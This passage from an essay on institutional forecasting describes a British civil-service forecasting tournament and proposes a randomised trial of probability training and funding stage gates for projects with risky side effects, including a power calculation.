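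Some governments have built forecasting into their routines. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes an internal British tournament in which civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff make forecasts anonymously and vote for one another's comments. The tournament aims to improve long-range forecasting on subjects that immediate crises would otherwise crowd out. Anonymity is sensible because it lets junior analysts disagree with senior ones without penalty. But ministers can ignore even good forecasts. AI makes this problem more obvious because it can supply good forecasts and long lists of possible harms with little effort, so a lack of forecasts would not explain why an institution that uses it still fails to act.

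A research funder could test what is missing. It could recruit 200 teams planning projects that might have serious side effects and randomly assign half to a day's training in probabilities, premortems and consulting the people a project might affect. Separately, it would randomly assign half of the 200 to a stage gate like the one SPICE faced, with reviewers who could withhold money until the team answered their questions. About 50 teams would have both, 50 only the training, 50 only the gate and 50 neither.

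The main outcome would be whether each team substantially redesigned, delayed or dropped its project within two years, as judged by experts who didn't know which teams had the training or the gate. The funder would also give every team the same questionnaire on humility, to find out whether people who say they are humbler change their plans more often.

Teams might make more changes simply because they are nervous, and so abandon safe work. To check for this, each team could also assess a few disguised plans from the past, as the engineers did with the torpedo, including some that led to real harm and some that led to false alarms. A good programme should make teams more cautious about only the dangerous plans.

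The trial would need a manageable number of teams. If 10 per cent of untrained teams would change their projects substantially anyway, and training raised that to 25 per cent, a trial with 200 teams would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether training works better with a gate than without one would take roughly four times as many teams, and probably several funders. That is a lot of effort for a one-day course, but if the gate alone worked as well as the gate and training together, funders could stop paying for the courses.
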